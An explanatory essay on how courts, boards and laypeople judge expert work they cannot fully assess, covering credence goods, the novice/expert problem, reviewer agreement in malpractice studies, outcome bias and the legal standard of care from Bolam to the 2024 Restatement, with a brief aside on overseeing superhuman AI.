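# Malpractice standards and quality judgment in the oversight of human experts

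## Judging someone who knows more than you

A patient recovering from an operation usually cannot tell whether she needed it or whether the surgeon did it well. People who hire structural engineers or fund laboratories are in much the same position. Courts, licensing boards, regulators and the clients themselves still hold such experts to account. Anyone who checks an expert's work in one of these roles is an *overseer*. Most overseers could not do the work they check, and many could not say which of two competent practitioners is better. Often they judge only whether the work met a minimum standard, and do not grade work that met it.

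### Why the patient learns little from the outcome

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term *credence good* for a service whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. They extended an older classification by the economist Phillip Nelson, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* illustrates with everyday shopping. Petrol is an ordinary good, since drivers know what it is and where to get it. Clothes are search goods, which a buyer has to inspect first. Wine is an experience good, which a buyer judges by drinking it. Surgery is a credence good, because having had the operation is not enough for a patient to judge whether it was a good one.

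Both good and bad results can mislead a client about the quality of an expert's work. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a patient whose surgeon removed a healthy appendix. He feels fine afterwards, as he would if the appendix had been diseased. Similarly, a car brakes well after a garage replaces brake shoes that had plenty of wear left. A toothache also does not prove that the dentist neglected anything, because a wisdom tooth that was perfect at the last check-up can start to hurt later.

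A patient wants to compare how she is now with how she would have been with a different treatment or none, but she only sees the first. Her recovery depends on how ill she was, what the surgeon did and luck, and she cannot tell how much each contributed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe the customer's worry after paying the bill that the expert charged for work never done or did work nobody needed. The worry is reasonable because the same person often diagnoses the problem and sells the cure.

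Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review research on institutions that affect how such experts behave, including legal liability, reputation, competition and the separation of diagnosis from treatment. Liability works only if somebody can recognise bad work.

### What an overseer can inspect

An expert's credentials are the degrees, licences and posts they have held. Conduct is what the expert did on the job, such as which tests a doctor ordered or which loads an engineer calculated. Results are the outcomes of that work. A surgeon with perfect credentials can skip a basic check, and the patient may still recover.

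Credentials are the easiest of these to check and the least informative about any particular operation. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), which classifies the ways people judge experts, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans rank experience in the field above credentials. *Expertise and public policy* (Thomas and Buckmaster, 2013) explains their reason, which is that some people know a field from long practice but hold no certificate in it. But experience, like a credential or a track record, describes the person, so an overseer who wants to know about one operation has to look at what happened in it.

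It also matters who or what does the judging. A layperson has no training in the field. A *peer* has roughly the same training and skill as the person under review, and can follow conduct that a layperson cannot. A measuring instrument, such as a strain gauge on a bridge, gives a reading without any understanding of the work. A register of deaths within thirty days of surgery is, in effect, an instrument too. Instruments are best at measuring results, and somebody has to decide beforehand what they should measure. It isn't always clear who counts as a peer. Psychiatrists and surgeons are both doctors, but a critic who had worked in physician peer review, writing about *Rethinking Expertise*, asked how a psychiatrist is supposed to know who is a good surgeon.

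Courts act after the harm, when someone sues. A judge or jury, usually untrained in the craft, hears from the professional's peers and decides whether the professional must pay. Licensing boards decide who may practise and can restrict or withdraw a licence. Members of the profession commonly hold most of the seats. Regulators are public agencies that set rules for things such as buildings and medicines and check that people follow them, often before anyone gets hurt. Clients choose the expert, pay, and can go elsewhere next time. They have the most at stake and usually the least training, and researchers have run field tests to measure how much they can detect.

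### A line and a scale

A *minimum standard* is a line below which an overseer condemns work or conduct, without ranking anything above it. A *quality judgment* grades or ranks work along the whole scale, including the acceptable and the excellent. Applying a minimum standard is a different task from judging quality, not the same skill used with less precision.

An engineer who reviews a bridge design and finds no calculation of the loads the deck has to carry can send it back immediately, because she only needs to know that a bridge design must contain one. If she is instead comparing two complete, sound designs, a steel truss and a concrete arch, she has to weigh the price against eighty years of maintenance, predict how each will behave on that particular riverbed, and decide how much each consideration should count. She may not know enough to do this, and two better engineers who do may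 still disagree.

If acceptable work has to meet several separate requirements, breaking any one of them is enough to fail. An overseer who understands only the broken requirement can therefore sometimes tell that the work fails. Passing work is harder, because she has to check every requirement. If she understands only some of them, she can honestly report only that she found nothing wrong. To rank pieces of work, she needs to understand everything that matters and how to weigh the trade-offs.

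The missing calculation is also a fault in the designer's conduct. The bridge might still stand for a century because the designer guessed well. Even a design that includes every calculation might rely on a wrong figure for the soil, which the reviewer would never think to question.

Merit can be easier to see than failure where a good measure exists. Someone who knows nothing about running can rank sprinters with a stopwatch but could not find the flaw in a stride. A beginner at chess can use ratings to rank two grandmasters whose mistakes the beginner would never spot on the board. So the claim that failure is easier to see than merit holds, if at all, only where there is no trustworthy measure.

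### What a novice has to go on

Philosophers have long asked how well a person can judge an expert without the relevant knowledge. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) considers a more specific case, in which two experts contradict each other and a novice has no opinion on the subject that he trusts enough to use. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use instead: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

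Arguments are of limited help to a novice because he cannot check much of what an expert says. He can still watch two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more, but it is weak because well-coached witnesses can do the same. Experts' interests also matter, and they are easier to look up. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

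Counting how many experts agree is trickier. In Bayesian terms, what a novice should take from an expert's belief in a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the expert would believe the claim if it were true divided by the probability that he would believe it if it were false. If an expert believes 80% of the true claims of this sort and 20% of the false ones, the ratio is 4. A second expert who is just as good, and who reached her view independently, multiplies it by another 4, to 16. But if she simply follows the first expert, she will agree with him whether the claim is true or false, so her factor is 1 and the ratio stays at 4. Goldman shows that it stays at 4 even if she follows him only 40% of the time, so long as she is as likely to do so when he is wrong as when he is right. The agreement of ten peers who picked up the same habit from the same teacher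 may therefore be no better evidence than the opinion of one.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but he objects to the proof offered for that claim. He thinks it rests on an illegitimate assumption and on a principle that is not true in general. The dispute matters to any overseer who relies on what most of a profession thinks.

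Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A claim that a layperson can't check now may be easy for everyone to check later. Hardly anyone can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but people in the street there will know on the day. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something. A novice can also judge a repair by seeing whether the air conditioning comes back on. Goldman adds that the system should recover faster than untreated systems do. A patient can't make that comparison for herself, because she can't see how she would have fared without treatment. What may be the best of the five kinds of evidence is therefore at its weakest for credence goods, at least when one patient is judging one operation. A hospital that counts deaths across thousands of patients can do better. Goldman points out that a juror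 has no chance to collect track records at all.

The novice could instead try to work out the answer himself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique, agrees with Goldman that this is a very poor option, given the experts' advantage in training.

Goldman asks which of two experts a novice should trust more. He does not ask whether the novice would find it easier to notice that one of them had failed outright, but his definition of an expert allows for that idea. He defines expertise largely as knowing more truths than most people do, but he also requires a substantial body of knowledge as a minimum.

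### Looking up and looking down

Collins and Evans separate judgments based on understanding the subject from judgments based on understanding people. Someone who decides that an expert has a financial stake in the answer, or keeps contradicting himself, is using ordinary social sense. Living nearby can sharpen that sense, as Thomas and Buckmaster show with people around the Sellafield nuclear plant in north-west England, who had heard enough misleading official statements over the years to be wary of the next one. *Transmuted Expertise* (2011), an article from the same research programme, argues that people without sustained contact with a field cannot acquire what they need to make technical judgments about it, so they have to make social ones instead.

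Specialists can use their knowledge of a subject to judge people less skilled than themselves, but not people more skilled. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the book, calls such judgments "down-directional". People who have learned a field's language and conventions without practising it are a partial exception, such as the architect in the notes who can recommend tiles but has never laid one. Collins and Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, had already distinguished this "interactive" expertise from the "contributory" expertise of those who do the work. Many regulators, like the architect, have only interactive expertise.

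Together with the bridge example, this suggests that failure is easier to see than merit. A reviewer can catch an expert's elementary mistakes because they involve things he also knows. An ordinary engineer, for example, can spot a great engineer's arithmetic error even though he can't judge her best work.

Psychological research supports about half of this. Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, reviewed studies of how people judge expertise and concluded that most people fail to recognise genius and superior ideas in others because their own expertise is flawed. Dizdarević, Leskovar and Vukovič (2024), in *Primus inter pares effect in high schools*, remark that everyone in a team quickly recognises the low performers and their mistakes, while the best member's decisions can look like mistakes to the rest. This remark is weak evidence, since it is a passing summary of earlier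 work in a paper about how Slovenian school-leavers rate themselves. The danger is still real. If excellence can look like error to less skilled reviewers, they will sometimes condemn the best work when they apply a minimum standard.

Other evidence counts against the argument. Dunning and Patton (2026), in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, discuss experiments in which Dunning's group showed some people a set of scientific headlines and showed others the same headlines with their claims reversed. If 70% call a headline true, about 30% should call its reverse true, so the two figures should average 50%. The average was usually well above that, because people lean towards believing what they read. Those who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising the true headlines, but their main advantage was in rejecting the false ones, which suggests that expertise is especially important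 for spotting falsehoods. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* makes a related point about self-assessment, that doctors often need the same knowledge to check their performance as they need to perform, or nearly the same.

Both can be true because some failures are easier to detect than others. Telling a false headline from a true one takes knowledge of the subject, whereas a missing load calculation leaves a gap on the page. Overseers with modest knowledge have a decent chance of catching failures that somebody has already described, such as skipping a required step or exceeding a known design limit, but a poor chance of catching failures that look like competent work. How much of the harm done by experts comes from each kind of failure is an empirical question, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for surgeons as for engineers.

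### Why the question arises for AI

A *superhuman AI* does a given kind of work better than any human who could review it, so it has no human peers. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) includes a small experiment on a milder version of this problem, in which experts revisited the questions where their scores for research reports differed most from an AI model's. They kept their own view about equally often whether the topic was in their field or only close to it, but they deferred to the model more often when it was only close. Deferring may have been sensible, but a reviewer at the edge of her knowledge has little means of telling whether it is. Whether a minimum standard would help her depends on whether people can describe an AI system's failures before they encounter them.

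## Negligence, honest error and bad luck

Courts hold professionals to a minimum standard mainly through the law of negligence. *Negligence* is conduct that, whatever its outcome, falls below the *standard of care*, the level of care the law requires of a professional. Judges and juries base that level largely on what the profession ordinarily does. Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991), in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, give the example of a drug reaction. If a doctor properly prescribes a drug to a patient who has never taken it and she reacts badly, the reaction is bad luck. If her chart already showed that she was sensitive to the drug, the same reaction is probably due to negligence.

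### What a patient has to prove

A patient must show more than negligent conduct to win a lawsuit. *CACI No. 500. Medical Negligence* (2024), the Judicial Council of California's guidance for judges instructing juries, lists four elements: the doctor had a duty to use the skill and care that others in the profession commonly use, the doctor breached that duty, the breach caused an injury, and the patient suffered actual loss or damage.

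Duty is usually easy to prove, because a surgeon takes it on by agreeing to treat someone. Causation can be much harder. The patient has to show that she would more likely than not have done better without the breach, and a fifty-fifty chance isn't enough. So a surgeon who skips a safety check without harming the patient owes no damages, and neither does one whose mistake had a one-in-three chance of having caused the injury, even though both fell below the standard.

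*Gross negligence* is a more serious failure of care than ordinary negligence. The Judicial Council of California, in *CACI No. 425. “Gross Negligence” Explained* (2025), defines it as taking no care at all, or as an "extreme departure" from the way a careful person would behave. Most courts treat the difference between gross and ordinary negligence as one of degree. The legal scholar William Prosser recorded a description of gross negligence as failing to take even the care that a careless person would take. Recklessness differs from both because it means deliberately doing something that one knows, or should know, will very probably cause harm. California requires proof of at least gross negligence in some cases where it doesn't want people to be liable for ordinary mistakes. For example, it protects doctors who give certain kinds of emergency help from being sued unless they were grossly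 negligent or worse.

### Three operations

Loretta Day had a nodule on one lobe of her thyroid. Her surgeon, Bruce Johnson, decided during the operation to remove both lobes. She bled internally, needed emergency surgery and spent a week on a ventilator. A few weeks later her vocal cords stopped moving, leaving her with a permanent speaking disability. She argued that Johnson had misjudged her condition, chosen the wrong treatment and used a technique that damaged her nerves. The jury found that he had not been negligent.

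Her appeal to the Colorado Supreme Court, *Day v. Johnson* (2011), challenged the trial judge's instruction to the jury that an exercise of judgment with an unsuccessful outcome "does not, by itself, mean that a physician was negligent". The court approved the instruction because the words "by itself" left the jurors to decide whether a reasonably careful specialist would have made Johnson's choices. It contrasted this wording with phrases such as "honest mistake" and "good faith judgment", which judges in other states had rejected because they imply that only a dishonest doctor can be negligent, when a surgeon who sincerely does his best can still fall below the standard.

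In 1994 a vascular surgeon, John Ricotta, tied off a patient's renal artery, which carries blood to the kidney, while removing her adrenal gland. The trial judge told the jury that doctors are not liable for a mere error in judgment, and the jury cleared Ricotta. In *Nestorowich v. Ricotta* (2002), the New York Court of Appeals held that this instruction belongs only in cases where the doctor chose between medically acceptable alternatives. The lower court's opinion (available on FindLaw) records that nobody disputed that tying off the artery was not an acceptable alternative. The Court of Appeals still let the verdict stand because it thought the wrong instruction had made no difference.

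That result makes sense once the mistake is separated from the care taken. Ricotta certainly made an error, but it takes a surgeon to judge whether a careful surgeon could have made the same one in that patient's abdomen. California law also allows for such errors. In *Gearhart v. United States* (2016), a federal court quoted the state's rule that a practitioner is not necessarily negligent for an error that was reasonable in the circumstances. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 506. Alternative Methods of Care* (2023), a doctor is also not necessarily negligent for choosing one accepted treatment when another would have turned out better.

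Judges still get the distinction wrong. In April 2026 a New York appeals court ordered a new trial in *Burns v. Sobieraj* because the trial judge had given the jury the error-in-judgment instruction (New York Appellate Digest). The appeals court feared that jurors would excuse a doctor for using his best judgment even if his care fell short of accepted standards.

The last operation is the most extreme. Hurst (2026), in *Surgeon struck off after wrongly connecting patient's organs in botched op*, reports on a surgeon who lost the right to practise after joining a patient's organs together wrongly. The patient was in "uncontrollable pain" and could have died if another surgeon had not corrected the error in a second operation. The error may well be an extreme departure, since no school of surgery teaches that connection as an option, although losing a licence is not the same as a court finding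 of gross negligence.

### What surgeons forgive

Surgeons sort one another's errors differently. In the 1970s, the sociologist Charles Bosk spent eighteen months watching senior surgeons at an American teaching hospital judge their trainees. His book *Forgive and Remember* (1979) distinguishes technical errors, which are failures of skill such as a badly placed stitch, from judgment errors, which are wrong decisions such as operating too late. The senior surgeons expected some of both from trainees, and forgave those who owned up quickly and did not keep making the same mistake.

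The senior surgeons were much harder on what Bosk called normative errors, which were breaches of professional duty, such as hiding a complication or claiming to have examined a patient the trainee had never seen. They took such an error as evidence of bad character, and it could end the trainee's career at the hospital. Bosk also described "quasi-normative" errors, in which a trainee ignored one senior surgeon's personal way of doing things. These could cause just as much trouble, even if another surgeon there did it the trainee's way.

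This ranking of errors makes sense for a senior surgeon who cannot be at every bedside and depends on trainees' reports to find bad stitches. A bad stitch harms one patient, but a trainee who lies makes all his reports useless. Negligence law nearly reverses this ranking. A surgeon who places a stitch with less than ordinary skill has breached the standard even if he admits it promptly, while a patient whose doctor lied about examining her has no negligence claim if she comes to no harm.

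Breaches of duty are also easier for an overseer who knows little surgery to detect, because noticing that an examination recorded in the notes never took place requires no surgical skill. But Bosk's surgeons could safely forgive technical errors partly because they were skilled enough to see when a trainee was making too many. He studied experts judging less skilled people in one hospital, and a layperson who copied their leniency could not tell when the errors had become too frequent.

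### How far reviewers agree

A court needs someone qualified to judge from the records whether the care was negligent. Researchers have tested how reliably doctors make this judgment by giving the same records to more than one doctor.

Brennan and colleagues took a random sample of about 30,000 records of 1984 hospital stays in New York State. Nurses and records analysts screened them for signs of trouble, and two doctors independently reviewed each of the 7,743 that remained. The researchers estimated that medical care had injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays and that negligence had injured them in 1.0%. To check the doctors' reliability, a second team reviewed the records from two of the hospitals. The teams agreed 89% of the time on whether care had caused an injury and 93% of the time on whether there had been negligence.

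The 93% is actually the worse result. Most records show no negligence, so reviewers would agree on most of them even if they were guessing. Two people who each picked 5% of the records at random, without opening them, would agree on about 90%. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.61 for injuries caused by care and 0.24 for negligence.

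Doctors disagree even on the easier question of whether care caused the injury. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (Localio and colleagues, 1996) analysed 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 doctors from the same New York project. Both doctors found an injury caused by care in 757 cases (10%), and they disagreed sharply in 971 (12.9%). Some doctors were also much more likely than others to blame the care. After adjusting for differences in the records they had read, one doctor found at least slight evidence of such an injury in 9.9% of records and another in 43.7%.

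The doctors agreed most about wound infections and least about injuries blamed on a missed diagnosis or a failure to treat. So a missing step is not always the easiest failure to spot. Everyone knows beforehand that a bridge design needs a load calculation, but a missed diagnosis counts as a failure only if the signs were clear enough at the time, and reviewers often disagree about whether they were.

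To learn what doctors mean when they call a death preventable, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had 14 internists review the records of 111 patients who died in seven US veterans' hospitals. *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001) reports that the reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable, similar to the rates in earlier studies. But when one reviewer blamed a death on an error, most of the others almost always disagreed, according to KFF Health News, in *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. Hayward and Hofer also estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good health with the best care.

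Lucian Leape, who had worked on the New York study and on a well-known estimate of 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year from medical error in the United States, objected strongly to the 0.5% figure. In Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001), he said it defied common sense and rested on repeated reviews of just 62 unrepresentative patients. He also thought it unethical to imply that an error matters less if the patient was dying anyway. These are good objections to the 0.5%, but they don't show that the reviewers' judgments were reliable, and Leape himself believed that bias "looms large" whenever doctors judge the results of care.

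Hayward told the same newsletter that most of these "errors" were difficult decisions about very sick patients, and that many were differences of opinion. He said that blunders happened but were not the majority of cases in which care had raised the risk of death. If he is right, an overseer who catches every blunder will still miss most of the cases that reviewers call preventable. A court probably should not condemn anyone for those remaining cases.

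None of these studies looked at blatant negligence alone, and doctors may agree more about cases such as a surgeon operating on the wrong leg. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012) gives some idea of how much doctors agree at the extremes. Thirty doctors judged whether medical care had caused each of 319 poor outcomes. In seven cases, all 30 said it had not. They never all agreed that it had, and at most 28 did so in any one case.

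### Knowing how it ended

Negligence is supposed to depend on conduct, whatever the outcome, but reviewers find it hard to ignore the outcome once they know it. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases in which something had gone wrong under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care, showing each of them only one version of a case. The share of ratings of appropriate care fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to temporary.

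Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. In experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), people judged medical decisions and gambles knowing everything the decision-maker had known. They still rated the thinking as better when things turned out well, although those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't count.

The bias can push the same work across a pass mark. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands scored diagnostic decisions in deliberately ambiguous cases out of ten, with five or less meaning insufficient. The average was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. The 191 doctors in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome* also gave lower ratings after a bad outcome in three of four cases. The exception was a headache case written to show excellent care.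 This single case is only weak evidence that outcomes sway people most when the care itself is debatable.

Outcome bias makes the New York figures harder to interpret. Brennan and colleagues' reviewers found that negligence caused 22% of the injuries that disabled a patient for less than a month, 34% of those that led to permanent total disability and 51% of those that led to death. Perhaps negligent care causes more serious injuries, or perhaps the reviewers were harsher when they knew that the patient had died. Courts can't easily avoid this problem, because a patient without an injury has no case, so the experts who testify nearly always know that the outcome was bad.

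### Why most accusations could be wrong

Even a fairly good reviewer will mostly accuse the innocent if negligence is rare. Suppose she reads 10,000 cases, of which 100, or 1%, involve negligence. She catches 80 of those (80%) and wrongly flags 990 of the other 9,900 (10%). Only about 7% of the 1,070 cases she flags involve negligence.

Suppose a second, equally good reviewer reads every case independently, and a case counts only if both flag it. Both will flag 64 of the negligent cases (80% of 80) and 99 of the others (10% of 990). About 39% of the cases that count are then negligent, but the reviewers miss 36 negligent cases instead of 20. If a third reviewer also had to flag each case, that share would rise to about 84%, but the three would miss nearly half the negligent cases.

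Real reviewers may be less accurate than this. Forster and colleagues estimated that their typical doctor identified 64% of the outcomes that care had caused and wrongly blamed care for 17% of the rest. The doctors were judging cause rather than negligence. But if the same error rates applied to negligence, and 1% of cases involved it, fewer than 4% of the cases flagged by one reviewer would be negligent, as would about one in eight of those flagged by two independent reviewers.

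The weak assumption is that the reviewers err independently, so that when one wrongly flags a case, the other is no more likely than usual to flag it too. But both read the same chart, often written by the doctor under review, both know how the patient fared, and they may have had similar training. Suppose that a tenth of the 9,900 blameless cases ended terribly, and that each reviewer wrongly flags 55% of those but only 5% of the rest. Each still flags 10% of blameless cases overall, but both now flag the same blameless case about 322 times instead of 99. The share of jointly flagged cases that are really negligent drops from 39% to about 17%.

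Choosing reviewers who agree with one another does not solve this. Forster and colleagues recruited doctors from different institutions and did not let them confer, and they suspect that earlier studies found more agreement because their reviewers were more alike. Their own accuracy estimates have a related weakness. The right answers for the 319 cases were unknown, so they used a statistical model to infer them from the pattern of agreement among the 30 doctors. If most of those doctors shared a mistaken belief about when to stop a blood thinner, for example, the model would have counted that belief as correct and rated the few doctors who disagreed as less accurate.

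## Customary practice as the legal standard of care

For most of the past century, judges have let doctors meet the standard of care by following *customary practice*, meaning what members of the profession ordinarily do in the same circumstances. Most other trades do not have this protection. Under this standard, a doctor who acted on a mistaken belief about blood thinners would usually have avoided liability if most other doctors shared it.

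### Tugboats and surgeons

In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges up the American east coast met a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug owners supplied one at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Common practice was evidence of reasonable care, but it didn't settle whether the owners had taken reasonable care.

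Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, writes that American courts have treated doctors differently partly because jurors cannot work out for themselves what good medicine is. In 1937 the Missouri Supreme Court said juries should not be free to call a treatment negligent when the most skilful surgeons all used it. A juror who doesn't know how to set a broken leg can still understand a surgeon's explanation of how surgeons do it.

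The other reason is trust. The Arizona Supreme Court said in 1985 that doctors may set their own standard of care, and car engineers may not, because doctors set their standards mainly to protect the public rather than to make money. Trust must explain most of the difference, since jurors can't design a steering column either, and courts still let them decide whether a carmaker was careless. Peters adds that American doctors were under the same rule as everyone else at the start of the twentieth century, and gained their privilege as their social status rose.

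### Bolam and its limits

The English rule is even kinder to doctors. In 1954 John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy for depression at a London psychiatric hospital. His doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, and the convulsions broke his pelvis. Some experts at the trial would have used a relaxant, but others avoided them because they carried a small risk of death. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury how to deal with such a disagreement, and the jury cleared the hospital. Gatehouse Chambers' *Invitation to treat* (2023) gives the test as whether the doctor followed a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical opinion".

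That body of opinion need not be a majority, so a doctor whose method most of her colleagues have abandoned still meets the standard if a respectable minority defends it. The test therefore does not require a court to choose between two schools of medicine, but it leaves open what makes a school "responsible".

The House of Lords took up that question in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing trouble when a nurse twice called for a senior doctor, who did not come. He then stopped breathing and suffered severe brain damage. The hospital admitted that the doctor should have come. But she said that even if she had come, she would not have put a tube into his airway, so the family had to show that not inserting one would also have been negligent. Five experts said that any competent doctor would have inserted the tube, and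 three said it would have been inappropriate.

The Lords held that a judge need not accept an opinion just because distinguished doctors hold it. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a logically defensible conclusion. Judges should rarely reject an expert view on this ground, and the Lords did not do so in Patrick's case, so the hospital won. A judge with no medical training can use this check to catch an expert who never considered an obvious risk, but it is much less useful for catching one who considered the risk and badly underestimated it.

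Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), professional practice no longer decides which risks doctors must disclose. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which tends to produce large babies, and there was a 9–10% risk that her son's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention the risk, partly because she thought most women told of it would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the boy was born with cerebral palsy. Under the earlier House of Lords decision in *Sidaway*, the obstetrician could defend her silence by showing that responsible colleagues would also have kept quiet. The UK Supreme Court departed from *Sidaway*, as *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* (2024) explains. Doctors must now take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material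 if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would.

The decision makes sense as a division of labour. Estimating the chance of a stuck shoulder takes medical training, but obstetricians have no special skill in deciding whether a 9% chance is too high.

*Montgomery* left unclear who decides which alternatives are reasonable. According to the summary of the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a 39-year-old man went into hospital with chest pain in 2012. His cardiologist considered pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, but could not clearly diagnose it. When she saw him during his second stay, he denied having any pain, so she did not prescribe or mention anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. He went home and died of a cardiac arrest the next day. Some doctors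 would have prescribed the drugs, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported her decision.

His family argued that the court should decide which treatments a doctor has to mention. The judges unanimously disagreed and applied the *Bolam* test. In their example, a diagnosis has ten possible treatments. If the doctor rules out six, and responsible colleagues would support that, she has to explain only the other four. The judges thought that any other rule would leave the law uncertain, bombard patients with information and make doctors describe treatments they considered inappropriate. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) points out that a doctor still can't describe only the treatment she prefers. But where doctors are divided, a patient may never learn that another doctor in the same hospital would have offered him a different treatment.

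### From the town to the nation

Nineteenth-century American courts compared a doctor with others in the same town or a similar one, since country doctors had little access to new knowledge. This strongly protected local habits. In *Brune v. Belinkoff* (1968), an anaesthetist in New Bedford, Massachusetts, had given a woman in childbirth eight milligrams of a spinal anaesthetic. That was the usual dose in New Bedford, but there was evidence that good practice called for five or less, as in Boston, fifty miles away. Her leg was left numb and weak. The trial judge told jurors that even if New Bedford's doctors were only half as good as Boston's, the anaesthetist only had to match those in New Bedford. The state's highest court ordered a new trial and abandoned the local rule, though it let jurors consider the resources a doctor had.

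Most other states have moved the same way. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2026) says that courts have overwhelmingly rejected strictly local standards but may still consider local conditions. Alabama is a partial exception. *The Asymmetrical Shield* (Coleman), a podcast by a doctor who practises there, says that state law still compares doctors with others in the "same general neighborhood".

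A national standard exposes New Bedford's mistakes because Boston does things differently. It can't expose a mistake that every city makes.

### Barbara Helling's eyes

Barbara Helling first saw her ophthalmologists in 1959 for nearsightedness, and from 1963 she returned repeatedly with complaints they attributed to her contact lenses. They first measured the pressure in her eyes in October 1968, when she was 32. She had glaucoma, in which rising pressure destroys the optic nerve, and had already lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Experts for both sides in her malpractice suit agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease.

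The jury cleared the doctors, but the Supreme Court of Washington reversed that verdict in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). The court quoted *The T.J. Hooper* and declared the doctors negligent without sending the question back to a jury. It reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and fairly cheap, and that a patient under 40 deserved the same protection as anyone else.

Hand later wrote the ordinary rule of negligence as algebra, in a 1947 case about another barge. A person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

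B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose the pressure test cost $5. With P at one in 25,000, omitting it is negligent if losing one's sight is a loss of more than $125,000, which seems easily true. But a high reading only leads to more tests, as Justice Utter noted in a separate opinion. If 5% of healthy patients had high readings and each follow-up cost $100, the burden would double to $10 a patient and the threshold to $250,000. Patients would also need retesting as they aged. Testing might still be worthwhile, but the opinion has no figures for cost or false alarms. Judges who overrule a profession take on this sort of calculation, and the custom rule exists largely to spare them from it.

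Utter agreed with the result but disliked blaming doctors who had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He would have imposed *strict liability*, which makes someone pay for a harm without finding them at fault. On that view, the doctors should bear the loss because they could have prevented the blindness with a harmless test.

Washington's legislature tried to undo *Helling* the next year. The original bill would have held doctors to the skill and care "practiced" by others in the profession, but the version that passed used "possessed" instead. The Supreme Court of Washington's majority relied on that word in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another glaucoma case. It reasoned that ophthalmologists possess the skill to do a simple test whether or not they normally do it, so *Helling* still applied. Two dissenting judges thought this plainly defeated the legislature's purpose. According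 to LexPlug's *Harris v. Groth*, the court later read "reasonably prudent" in another Washington statute as keeping *Helling*'s principle too.

Few judges elsewhere went so far. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) found that no reported New Jersey decision had ever cited *Helling*. But many states moved away from custom more quietly. Peters counted twelve jurisdictions that had expressly rejected reliance on custom by 2000, and nine more that judged doctors by what a reasonable physician would do. Wyoming's Supreme Court explained that doctors can't excuse negligence by pointing out that others "practice the same kind of negligence". Nebraska's Supreme Court, however, still defined the standard by customary practice in 2018.

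### The 2024 Restatement

The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors. Its *Restatements* summarise and clarify the law that American judges have made, and courts often cite them but do not have to follow them. On 17 May 2024, the Institute's members approved its first Restatement of medical malpractice law (American Law Institute, *Torts*, 2024).

Under section 5, a doctor must meet the level of skill that is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Those circumstances include the patient's condition, the medical knowledge of the time, the resources available, differences between groups of providers, and anything the doctor claimed about her own skill. Customary practice remains important evidence. The official comments describe prevailing practices as usually competent, but add that "it should be no defense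 that many other providers render similarly deficient care". Earlier drafts came close to presuming that custom was correct. The fiercest objections came from patients' lawyers, who thought the new standard gave custom too much weight. Peters, who advised the drafters, had expected doctors' lawyers to object that it gave custom too little. The drafters removed the presumption in January 2024.

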